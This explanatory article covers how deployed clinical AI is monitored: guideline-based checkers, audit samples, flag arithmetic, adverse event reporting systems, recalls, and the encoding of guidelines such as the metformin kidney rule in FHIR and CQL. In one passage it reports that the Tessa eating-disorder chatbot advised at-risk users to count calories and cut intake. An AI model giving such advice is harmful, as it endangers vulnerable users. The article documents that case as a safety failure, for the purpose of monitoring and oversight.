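# Monitoring deployed clinical AI against medical guidelines and escalating cases to physicians

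## What is monitored, and the two ways errors come to light

Clinical AI is machine learning software that produces a diagnosis, risk score, triage decision or treatment recommendation for a real patient. Developers test it before deployment, but tests on past data cannot establish how it will behave with new patients in a particular clinic. Once it is in use, staff or other software monitor it by comparing its recommendations with a standard of good care, passing doubtful ones to a clinician, and tracking how often it makes mistakes.

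### The systems in use

Risk scores are among the older kinds of clinical AI. Software in the electronic health record uses a patient's vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Image-reading software searches scans for a tumour or a brain bleed. More recently, clinicians have started using large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can read clinical notes and write recommendations in ordinary language. Other systems deal directly with patients, answering questions about symptoms or, in Utah, renewing prescriptions.

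The American Medical Association reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of physicians in its 2026 survey used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Much of that use is for paperwork, which falls outside the definition above. But nearly 40% of respondents said they use AI to summarize research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024, and a wrong summary of the standard of care can easily lead to the wrong treatment.

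In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises products that meet the legal definition of a medical device. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 AI-based devices on the agency's list in September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiovascular medicine. None uses an LLM or any other generative AI. Nearly all (1,553) reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and does not have to run a new clinical trial.

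So the list covers image readers well but barely covers the newer systems, partly for legal reasons. The Congressional Research Service, in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), explains that Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, including software that makes recommendations to health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for each one. An LLM assistant for doctors may therefore reach a clinic without FDA review. The exclusion does not cover software for patients. In March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing generative AI application from the company RecovryAI "breakthrough" designation, a status that speeds up review but does not authorise sale.

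Authorisation is also weak evidence that patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (PLOS Digital Health), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025, a total of 1,357 after removing duplicates. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and ran automated searches of PubMed, the main index of medical research. Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a registered trial, and 12 had posted results. Three had a trial whose main measure was a patient-centred outcome, such as death, serious illness or ability to function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or some other stand-in for benefit, and only three of the 34 concerned treatment.

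Three is probably an undercount, because searches like these miss trials whose numbers do not appear on an FDA page and trials published under another product name. But even thirty such devices would be only about 2% of the total. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023, found reports of a randomised trial for six. For most clinical AI, then, monitoring it in use is the main way to learn how it affects patients.

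### Why a guideline can serve as the yardstick

Judging a recommendation wrong requires something to compare it with. The patient's outcome works tolerably well for some image readers, since a biopsy can settle whether the tumour was there, but it is harder to use for treatment. For example, an AI assistant might recommend metformin, a common first drug for type 2 diabetes, to a man whose kidneys work poorly. The drug can build up in his body and contribute to lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, but this is rare. Most likely he takes the tablets for months and feels fine, and if he does fall ill, he may go to a hospital whose records the clinic never sees. The clinic learns the outcome late or never, and a good outcome would not show that the advice was good.

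The assistant's recommendation can be checked against a clinical guideline the same day, without waiting to see whether the patient comes to harm. A guideline is a published set of recommendations for a condition, written by a panel that a medical society or public body convenes. The panel reviews the research and usually grades each recommendation by its strength and by the quality of the evidence. Panels advise against metformin when a patient's eGFR, an estimate of kidney function from a blood test, falls below 30 (a healthy young adult has a value of 90 or more). If the man's last result was 24, the assistant's recommendation is a deviation, meaning that it differs from the guideline that applies to him.

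Agreement with a guideline is only a proxy for being correct. Some deviations are justified, meaning that a competent physician would defend them on the facts of the case. For example, a frail 88-year-old woman who keeps falling may do better with a higher blood pressure target than the standard one. Recommendation grades help a little, because a panel that makes a weak recommendation expects a fair number of patients to choose otherwise. Deviating from a weak recommendation is therefore poor evidence of a mistake. Guidelines also conflict with one another, go out of date and do not cover every patient. Turning them into rules that a computer can apply takes judgement.

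Any measure of agreement has this problem. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite studies of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Its advice matched doctors' decisions 33% of the time in Denmark and, for gastric cancer, 12% of the time in China. They present these figures as failures, which they may have been. A 12% match is a reason to review the cases, but it does not by itself show whether the software or the doctors were wrong, or whether they were following different national practices.

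### Waiting for reports, or looking

Errors come to light in two ways. In reactive detection, a patient, clinician or outsider notices an error and reports it. In proactive surveillance, people examine a system's outputs whether or not anyone has complained.

Reactive detection costs little and can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. American device makers must report adverse events to the FDA in any case. But every step depends on someone noticing the error. The man on metformin has no reason to complain, and unless a pharmacist checks his kidney function, the error will go undetected. Staff also report only some of the errors they notice. Recall counts include only the faults that someone found. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 authorised AI devices in which 6% were linked to a recall, and nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

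Reactive detection is less reliable when patients use the software without a clinician, because clinicians are the people best able to notice errors. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers, among other things, ways of fitting the amount of monitoring to the risk. According to *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), the paper's framework allows for tighter controls on patient-facing functions because people without medical training are less able to recognise a wrong answer. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, an approach whose success would depend on how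 well the monitoring works.

There is little research on monitoring clinical AI in live use. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 for empirical studies of clinical AI after development, and found 18 that met their criteria. Only some of these followed a system in live use, mostly in rich countries and disproportionately in radiology. The review left out company documents and unpublished hospital reports, so more monitoring goes on than it could find. Outsiders have little evidence for judging how well that monitoring works.

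### One recommendation, or the whole system

Proactive surveillance can either check a single recommendation in time to change it or measure the error rate of the whole system, and these two tasks require different tools.

A checker automatically compares individual recommendations with the guideline. It may be a set of rules, a second AI model or both. It flags recommendations that may deviate harmfully from the guideline and those it cannot assess. The basic tool for monitoring the whole system is the audit sample, a randomly chosen set of outputs that experts review to estimate how often the system errs.

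Radiology has examples of both, though neither uses guidelines. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that most monitoring of radiology AI still consists of reviewing a small number of hand-labelled scans after the fact. This is laborious and gives a partial picture. The brief also describes a method for checking individual cases. Five other models examine the same brain scan as the commercial AI, and the radiologist uses the degree of agreement to judge how far to trust the result while the scan is still on the screen. The method needs no access to the commercial product's inner workings. However, it measures only uncertainty, and a poor image could cause all six models to err in the same direction.

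A hospital needs to monitor the whole system because its error rate can change. Drift is a change over time in patients, data, practice or the model itself that alters how well the system performs. For example, a clinic starts to see older patients, a laboratory changes how it reports a test, a panel revises a guideline, or the vendor updates the model. El Arab and colleagues also include changes in the behaviour of clinicians, who may come to rely on the software more than they did at first. Drift is difficult to regulate because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the FDA's scheme evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Since 2022 manufacturers have been able to describe planned changes in advance and have them authorised along with the product, but these plans cannot cover changes in the patients.

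Counting a good checker's flags cannot replace the second job, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an AI assistant in primary care makes 10,000 treatment recommendations a month, and 1% of them are seriously wrong. That is 100 bad recommendations and 9,900 acceptable ones. Suppose also that the checker has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of real errors, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it leaves alone 95% of acceptable recommendations. Each month it flags 80 of the 100 errors and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 acceptable recommendations, or 495. A physician who works through all 575 flags finds a serious error in 80 of them. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that mark real errors, is about 14%, or one in seven.

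| Errors in 10,000 recommendations | Specificity | Errors flagged | Errors missed | False flags | All flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 575 | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 80 | 20 | 99 | 179 | 45% |
| 200 | 95% | 160 | 40 | 490 | 650 | 25% |

The low PPV comes mostly from the rarity of errors. When 99 recommendations in 100 are acceptable, false flags outnumber true ones even at a low false-positive rate, and raising specificity from 95% to 99% reduces the physician's workload more than any gain in sensitivity could. In the last row, serious errors have doubled, but the total flag count has risen by only 13%, which a manager could easily attribute to a busy month.

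Clinical AI that raises alerts itself can be measured in the same way. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an older evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score that more than half of American hospitals had installed. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) even though it set off alerts for 18% of all inpatients, so a large number of alerts does not show that a system is catching the cases that matter.

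### From output to record

In the hypothetical service, the assistant reads the man's notes and recommends starting metformin. Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, the checker finds the guideline rule on kidney function and compares it with his latest eGFR, which is 24. The recommendation breaks the rule, so the checker flags it and the software holds the prescription. The checker should also raise a flag if the only blood test on file is three years old or in a scanned letter it can't process, because it can't then determine whether the recommendation follows the rule.

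The next step is escalation, which means passing the case to a named human clinician who has the authority and time to change the patient's care. A message to a shared inbox would not qualify. The physician sees the recommendation, the test result and the guideline passage together, agrees that the assistant was wrong, and prescribes a drug that suits a patient with poor kidney function. Alternatively, a newer result from another laboratory could put the patient's eGFR at 52, in which case the flag was false. In other cases, the physician may find that the deviation from the guideline was justified.

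The service then records the output, the versions of the model and the guideline, the data that the checker used, the physician's verdict and correction, and the time of each step. With a few hundred of these records, staff can see, for instance, that errors about kidney function began in the week of a model update, and report this to the vendor. El Arab and colleagues found monitoring more actionable where it was tied to a way of correcting the fault. However, staff cannot learn about the 20 serious errors a month that the checker missed from the flagged cases, because no physician reviewed those errors. To estimate how many errors the checker misses, experts have to draw their audit sample from all the assistant's recommendations, including those that raised no flag.

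## Complaints and incident reports: how they work and what they miss

A clinic with no checker and no audit sample still learns of some errors because patients and staff complain. Manufacturers and regulators learn of many faults this way too. But a complaint depends on several people each taking a step they could easily skip.

### From a harmed patient to a report

Suppose nobody stops the metformin prescription in the earlier example. The man with poor kidney function takes the tablets, and four months later an ambulance brings him to hospital with lactic acidosis. A doctor there has to recognise that the drug contributed, which is fairly easy to see from his blood results and list of medicines. Someone then has to connect the prescription with the software. The list names the prescriber but not the AI assistant, so the hospital doctor will probably assume that the man's own physician made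 a mistake. If that physician remembers the recommendation and looks it up, she can complain to the manufacturer or fill in a regulator's form, but doing either also puts on record that she signed a bad prescription.

If the software is legally a medical device, the manufacturer must then evaluate each complaint and decide whether it describes an event that the law requires it to report. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, almost any spoken or written message counts as a complaint if it alleges a deficiency in a device's safety or performance. One bad recommendation rarely shows whether the fault is isolated, so the company, and later the regulator, look for similar complaints.

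Some cases drop out at every step, and the losses multiply. Take the hypothetical service from the previous section, which makes 100 serious errors a month. Suppose that patients or staff notice 20% of them, attribute half of those to the AI, and report 10% of the ones they attribute to it:

100 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 1

Suppose a clinical AI makes 100 errors and 80 go unnoticed. Of the 20 that someone notices, 10 look like somebody else's mistake. Witnesses suspect the AI in the other 10 but report only one. These figures are only illustrative, but the share reported stays small for any plausible values. Even if staff reported half of the errors they traced to the AI, the service would hear about roughly five in a hundred.

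The number of reports is also hard to interpret. If a staff meeting persuades doctors to report 20% of these errors instead of 10%, reports rise from one a month to two, just as they would if the error rate had doubled. And if reports arrive independently at an average of one a month, about 37% of months will have none and about 26% will have two or more by chance alone. The one report is also not typical of the hundred errors. An overdose that makes a patient collapse has a good chance of being reported, but there is almost no chance of a report when the assistant never suggests a statin and the patient has a heart attack eight years later.

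Reporting of medical device problems was already weak before AI. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024) lists the usual reasons: staff do not link the event to the device, do not know how to report it, or work where reporting is uncommon. AI makes it even harder to link an event to the device. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, point out that patients and families are often the first to detect harm, but much of the AI in hospitals is invisible to them. Their complaints may therefore not mention AI.

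Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable list of every AI tool in the organisation, an AI flag in the existing incident system, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for flagging odd outputs. Some health systems already send any safety report that may involve AI to a specialist. These measures should make incidents easier to report and to attribute to AI, but they do little to detect errors like the 80 that nobody noticed.

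### Who has to report

The law requires more reporting from manufacturers than from anyone else. Each deadline in the table runs from the day the reporter learns of the event.

| Channel | Who must report, and what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Manufacturers: deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
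| FDA | Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient facilities: deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| EU device vigilance | Manufacturers: serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration, 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU AI Act (not yet applicable to medical devices) | Providers of AI medical devices: breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days in most cases |
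| UK device vigilance | Manufacturers: serious incidents | Same as EU device vigilance |
| UK Yellow Card | No duty; patients and clinicians volunteer | None |
| ECRI | No duty; anyone can volunteer | None |

American reports go into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a public database. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, the agency receives over two million reports a year on devices of all kinds. Hospitals must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they usually have to report a serious injury only to the manufacturer. They don't have to report a malfunction that hasn't hurt anyone. A physician's office has no duty to report at all, so if the man's physician works in one, she can choose whether to report. If the assistant falls outside the legal definition of a device, as some decision-support software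 for doctors does, its manufacturer has no duty to report to the FDA either.

Nearly all MAUDE reports come through manufacturers. According to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* (2026), which compares the Israeli and American systems, about 0.5% of MAUDE reports come from healthcare facilities and about 0.7% from volunteers.

The FDA is replacing the MAUDE database with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it launched in March 2026 to bring together reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. It planned to move MAUDE into the new system in May, but the old name and the monthly files were still in use after that, as The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) came out in August. The change affects how people search the reports, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that it does not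 alter what companies have to submit.

In the EU, manufacturers send incident reports to national authorities. A shared European database, EUDAMED, will eventually collect them, but *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* (2026) describes the database's incident module as still awaiting deployment. The AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI. For medical devices, the Act limits this duty to breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because device law already covers injuries. As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply the duty to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

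Britain's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964 as a way for doctors to report drug side effects. It now also accepts reports from the public and covers medical devices, including software and AI. Manufacturers report separately, under stricter rules that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025.

ECRI, an American nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology, runs a voluntary network for reporting device problems. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November 2026 that the network now covered AI and had begun to receive reports (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). A voluntary network could in principle accept reports about assistants that are not legally devices, which would fill a gap.

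### What the FDA's reports contain

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched the FDA's list of AI devices to MAUDE and found 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms (319) and a home blood glucose monitor (275). They write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports. This seems inconsistent with their breakdown by product type, in which the top four types make up 82%, but both figures show that the reports are very concentrated.

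Most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse events for 5.2% of the devices it covered, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. The other devices may work well, or few hospitals may use them, or their errors may go unrecognised. MAUDE data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show how often anyone uses a device. For the same reason, Babic and colleagues warn against reading the 594 reports as evidence that the two products are bad. The products' makers may be more diligent about reporting.

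The reports also often lack basic information. None of the 943 gives the location of the event (hospital, home or elsewhere). Of these reports, 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general, and 32% omit the date of the event, compared with 22%. The categories are misleading too. Both reports filed as deaths concern users of the glucose monitor, and the text of both indicates that the device was not involved. One "injury" report describes a heart patient whose scan analysis came back negative and who later needed urgent treatment. The company investigated and blamed a human analyst rather than the software.

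Outsiders also face obstacles when looking for patterns in the reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* found the search for AI incidents "highly burdensome", partly because device naming systems have no codes for AI. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* show that one event can produce four records if four parties report it, and that the agency removes the hospital's name before publication. The public files have fields for a lot number and an expiry date but no separate field for a software version. A researcher therefore cannot easily tell whether complaints began with an update or all came from one site.

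Better forms would fix some of this, but case-by-case reporting would still miss errors that show up only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. The device greatly overestimates the risk, but no single result looks like a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Someone has to compare the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group to find the fault. Case-by-case reporting misses differences in error rates between men and women, or between ethnic groups, for the same reason.

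*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many of the rest may have nothing to do with AI, since a listed device can also have other faults, such as a bad cable.

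Their main case was TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in its first three years or so on the market. After the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, the agency received at least 100, including reports of at least ten injuries. Two patients who suffered strokes have sued. The system's current owner says that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries. The increase is a good reason to investigate. But we cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many operations were done before and after the change, and the reports alone cannot show how much of the increase came from the AI and how much from wider use.

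Reports can still reveal unexpected problems. Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University analysed 266 MAUDE reports on AI devices. The university's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* states that 82% involved trouble acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. Problems with how people used the devices were less common but more likely to harm patients. Most safety research had concentrated on algorithms, so a monitoring plan based on it would have missed many of these problems. According to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), only 4% of the 266 reports described near misses, while 16% described actual harm. Near misses usually outnumber injuries, so people seem to report mostly after someone has been hurt.

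### What recalls add

When a fault is serious enough, the company recalls the product, which for software often means correcting it rather than withdrawing it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), the source of the previous section's figures on early recalls, reports 182 recalls, of which 109 concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements. The share of recalls that came within a year of clearance was about twice that for all devices that took the same regulatory route. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

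Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the unadjusted data. Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, their estimates were too uncertain to show much, which is unsurprising with only 43 recalled devices out of 903.

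Their data also suggest that public reports have little to do with recalls. Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a matching MAUDE report, and 22 appeared neither there nor in the safety notices that manufacturers publish in Europe. Matching by name probably missed some reports. But for many of these recalls, the company seems to have learned of the fault through its own testing, or through complaints that never became public reports. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days (about 15 months), but this does not show how long patients were exposed to a fault, because the researchers could not tell when each fault began.

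Software that runs on its own had a recall rate of 2.1%, against 12.1% for software combined with hardware. Standalone software may be safer, but it is also easy to correct with an update, and Lee and colleagues note that their count leaves out updates the company did not label as a recall. A low recall rate for an LLM assistant would therefore be weak evidence that it rarely errs.

### Three failures and who found them

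David Watkins, a British cancer specialist, began criticizing Babylon's symptom checker on Twitter in early 2017, under a pseudonym. Babylon was a London company, and National Health Service patients used its app. Watkins entered invented cases and published the results. In one pair from 2019, a man and a woman of the same age had sudden chest pain and nausea. The app suggested a heart problem for the man but a panic attack or depression for the woman.

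When Watkins gave up his anonymity in February 2020, Babylon called him a troll. The company said that he had run about 2,400 tests and that its clinicians had confirmed 20 real errors, which it had fixed. In December 2020, nearly four years after his first posts, the British device regulator wrote to him that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share". Babylon had been able to certify the product itself because it was in the lowest risk class, so no outside body had checked it before patients used it. Unlike a patient whom the app had falsely reassured, Watkins had the training to recognise wrong answers and was looking for them.

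The weakness of the Epic Sepsis Model came to light differently, through the evaluation described in the previous section, which Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2021. They compared the model's scores with the eventual diagnoses of 27,697 patients treated at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model missed many cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients with sepsis. In 183 (7%) of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, it caught a case that doctors had overlooked. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it.

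Complaints had not exposed this because a false alert annoys a nurse but injures nobody, and when the model misses a case of sepsis, nothing appears on the screen. Babic and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a hypothetical triage tool that doctors find useless. The doctors ignore it, and nobody files a report because the tool has not malfunctioned. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that Epic's model performed well only if they counted predictions from late in the hospital stay. With data from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for suspected infection, it scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

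A single complaint can reveal that a deployed chatbot is giving harmful advice, as happened with Tessa. This chatbot, on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was meant to help people avoid developing an eating disorder. Its designers wrote the original answers in advance and tested that version in a randomised trial with about 700 women, with encouraging results. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the software, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. On 29 May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted on Instagram that Tessa had given her advice that is dangerous for people at risk of one: to lose one to two pounds a week, count calories and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day.

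A NEDA official at first called the post a lie. Maxwell sent screenshots, and a psychologist who tried the chatbot got similar answers. NEDA took it offline the next day, but the feature that produced the advice had been added the year before. NEDA's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the charity had not seen such answers until then. The trial could not have revealed the fault because it tested the older version. A checker would have needed a rule against recommending weight loss to these users. That rule seems obvious now, but it would have been easy to leave out because the same advice is standard for many other patients.

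## Turning a guideline into rules a computer can check

In the hypothetical clinic, the checker stops the metformin prescription because someone has already written a rule about metformin and kidney function. Guideline panels write for doctors, who fill in what the text leaves out, so anyone who converts a recommendation into a rule has to settle questions the panel left open.

Software that comments on a doctor's plan dates back to at least the early 1980s, when Perry Miller at Yale built ATTENDING. It took an anaesthetist's plan for an operation and discussed its risks and the alternatives. About ten years later, HyperCritic critiqued general practitioners' care of patients with high blood pressure. Its developers compared its comments with those of eight expert physicians.

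In *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance*, Hatsek, Hochberg and colleagues (2024) tested DiscovErr, a more recent program of this kind, on the records of 10 patients with type 2 diabetes, covering about five years each. Three clinicians reviewed the same records, and the program made 91% of the comments that at least two of them made. Two diabetes experts assessed the program's comments on medicines and a sample of those on tests, and both judged 81% of them correct. The three clinicians had made 75%, 60% and 55% of the comments on a pooled list that included the program's valid ones. The sample is small, but it's plausible that people overlook things in five years of records.

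A checker for clinical AI does the same job, with the assistant's recommendation in place of the doctor's plan.

### What a rule contains

The table lists the parts of a rule for metformin, based on the advice the FDA (2016) required manufacturers to put on the drug's label. A label is not a guideline, but diabetes guidelines usually repeat the limits it sets.

| Part of the rule | Metformin and kidney function |
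|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Patients for whom the assistant recommends starting or continuing metformin |
| Data it needs | Latest eGFR and its date; current medicines |
| What it recommends | Do not use below an eGFR of 30; do not start between 30 and 45 |
| Special cases | Stop temporarily around some scans that use contrast dye |
| Strength | Contraindication below 30; weaker advice between 30 and 45 |
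| Version | FDA label change of April 2016 |

Some recommendations cannot take this form. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) uses cancer guidelines from NICE, which writes them for England and Wales. One statement in the guidelines was that every regional cancer alliance should have rapid access to a type of scan. This is advice to managers, so a recommendation for a single patient cannot violate it.

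Some recommendations are too vague for a computer to check. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Artificial Intelligence in Guideline Development and Implementation* (Chehab, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous wording as one of the main obstacles to computable guidelines. For example, "check kidney function regularly" cannot become a rule until someone decides how often to check it.

### The metformin rule in full

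The limits in the table are still current. *Metformin Beyond Glycemic Control*, a review from January 2026, advises against starting metformin below 45 and says to stop it below 30. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also rules out metformin below 30 and advises doctors to consider lower doses between 30 and 59. GPnotebook, a reference site for British doctors, gives 30 as the stopping point.

The checker first has to identify the drug. The FDA notice lists 21 brand names for medicines containing metformin, and 16 of them are combinations with another medicine. A rule that searches the assistant's recommendation for the word "metformin" would miss Janumet and Synjardy, so it needs a list of products that someone keeps up to date.

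It then checks for a kidney test. Under the label, doctors should obtain an eGFR before starting metformin and at least once a year afterwards, and more often in patients at higher risk of kidney problems, such as the elderly. The label does not specify how recent the first test must be. An Austrian guideline, *Antihyperglycemic treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus (Update 2026)*, has a shorter interval of three to six months. If the clinic's doctors choose 12 months for most patients and six for those over 75, the rule should record that the clinic set these limits, so that nobody later attributes them to the FDA.

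Once it has a valid test, the checker compares the result with the limits.

| Latest eGFR | Assistant recommends starting metformin | Assistant recommends continuing it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, unreadable or too old | Cannot judge | Cannot judge |
| Below 30 | Flag: contraindicated | Flag: stop the drug |
| 30 to 44 | Flag: not recommended | Flag, unless the notes show that a doctor has weighed benefits and risks |
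| 45 or above | No flag | No flag |

The man in the earlier example, whose eGFR is 24, gets the contraindication flag. A woman whose last result was 61, three years ago, gets "cannot judge", which also holds the prescription but takes only a blood test to resolve. If her old result had been 24, the output would be the same, but the physician should see the number, because kidneys that weak seldom recover.

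The checker must be able to output "cannot judge". If its only rule is "flag if eGFR is below 30", it won't flag a patient with no eGFR test on file, and the prescription will go through. Patients the clinic knows least about would then pass most easily. Gupta and colleagues warn of this problem in their own system, which treats any fact missing from the record as false. *CMQCIC-Bench* (2025), a Chinese test of how well LLMs calculate hospital quality indicators, avoids it by instructing the model to answer "Not Sure" when the record lacks a fact.

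Even numeric thresholds can be ambiguous. The FDA advises against starting metformin at an eGFR "between 30-45", which leaves unclear whether 45 itself is included. Elsewhere in the same notice, the FDA advises doctors to reassess patients who fall "below 45", so the table above puts 45 in the safe group. Laboratories can also calculate eGFR with different equations, and *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* points out that the FDA does not specify which one to use. A patient could therefore have an eGFR of 29 by one equation and 31 by another.

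Scans that use iodine-based dye need a separate rule. A patient whose eGFR is between 30 and 60 should stop metformin at or before the scan and have another kidney test 48 hours later. The same applies to patients with a history of liver disease, alcoholism or heart failure, whatever their eGFR. The checker needs the clinic's imaging bookings to apply this rule. A European version of the main rule would also need the dose, because the EMA's limits are 2,000 mg a day for an eGFR of 45 to 59 and 1,000 mg for 30 to 44, according to the French drug bulletin Prescrire.

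### Languages for writing rules

Programmers could write the metformin rule in any programming language, but other hospitals would find it hard to read or reuse, so specialists in medical informatics have developed their own languages for such rules.

Arden Syntax, which dates from around 1990, represents each rule as a separate module. Each module specifies the event that triggers it (such as a new laboratory result), the data to fetch, the logic to apply and the message to send. The main weakness of Arden Syntax is that the instructions for fetching data are specific to each hospital's records, so a hospital that borrows a module has to rewrite them.

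Later languages such as PROforma, GLIF and Asbru can describe care that unfolds over months. In Asbru, which DiscovErr uses, an author can state when a treatment plan should start, pause or end, and what it should achieve, such as a diastolic blood pressure below 85. Encoding guidelines in these languages also takes a lot of manual work.

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a widely used standard for exchanging health data, gives rules a standard way to fetch data. If two hospitals supply eGFR results in FHIR format with the same code, one rule can read both. Rule writers often write the logic in Clinical Quality Language (CQL), which is designed for querying patient records. In CQL, comparing a missing result with 30 gives null instead of true or false. The rule writer still has to specify that null means "cannot judge".

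FHIR can also hold the guideline itself, with one type of entry for the overall plan of care and another for each action. Separate extensions of the standard cover the evidence behind a recommendation and how to carry it out. A physician who receives a flag could in principle click through to the studies behind the rule.

The World Health Organization (WHO) divides the work into four levels. Level 1 is the narrative guideline. At level 2, experts restate it in a structured form that people can still read, like the table of eGFR ranges above. Level 3 is machine-readable code, usually FHIR and CQL, and level 4 is software that runs in a clinic. Level 2 helps because a kidney specialist can correct a table but probably can't correct CQL. *Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts* (Shivers, Amlung and colleagues, 2021) describes writing FHIR versions of WHO recommendations.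 It concludes that the work requires both clinical and technical knowledge, and that clinicians must validate the result before anyone uses it.

### A trial run in Berlin

Lichtner, Spies and colleagues (2023) applied a FHIR-based rule to real hospital records in *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations*. They first asked five intensive care doctors how they would check whether a ward was following a guideline. The doctors said they would check, for each patient, whether the recommendation applied and, if so, whether the team had carried it out. They also wanted to see the raw data behind any result from the software, because records contain errors.

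The program follows the same two steps. It selects the patients who meet the criteria for the recommendation, then checks which of them received the treatment. The researchers encoded one strong recommendation from the German COVID-19 guideline, which was to give the steroid dexamethasone to severely or critically ill patients. They ran the program on anonymised records from the Charité hospital in Berlin covering March 2020 to May 2021.

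The number of eligible patients rose and fell with the first two waves of the pandemic, as expected. In the second wave, more than 70% of them received treatment that followed the recommendation. According to Lichtner and colleagues, most of the shortfall came from patients transferred to the Charité from other hospitals. These patients had already received steroids, but the first hospital's records were in a different system, so the patients looked untreated.

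A live checker would have raised a false flag for each of these patients, even though the rule's logic was correct. This problem is probably common wherever patients use several providers. The study tested only whether the system was feasible, using a simple recommendation. It did not measure how often the program's verdicts were wrong or whether patients did better. The system cannot yet handle guidelines with several steps or ask a doctor for a missing fact.

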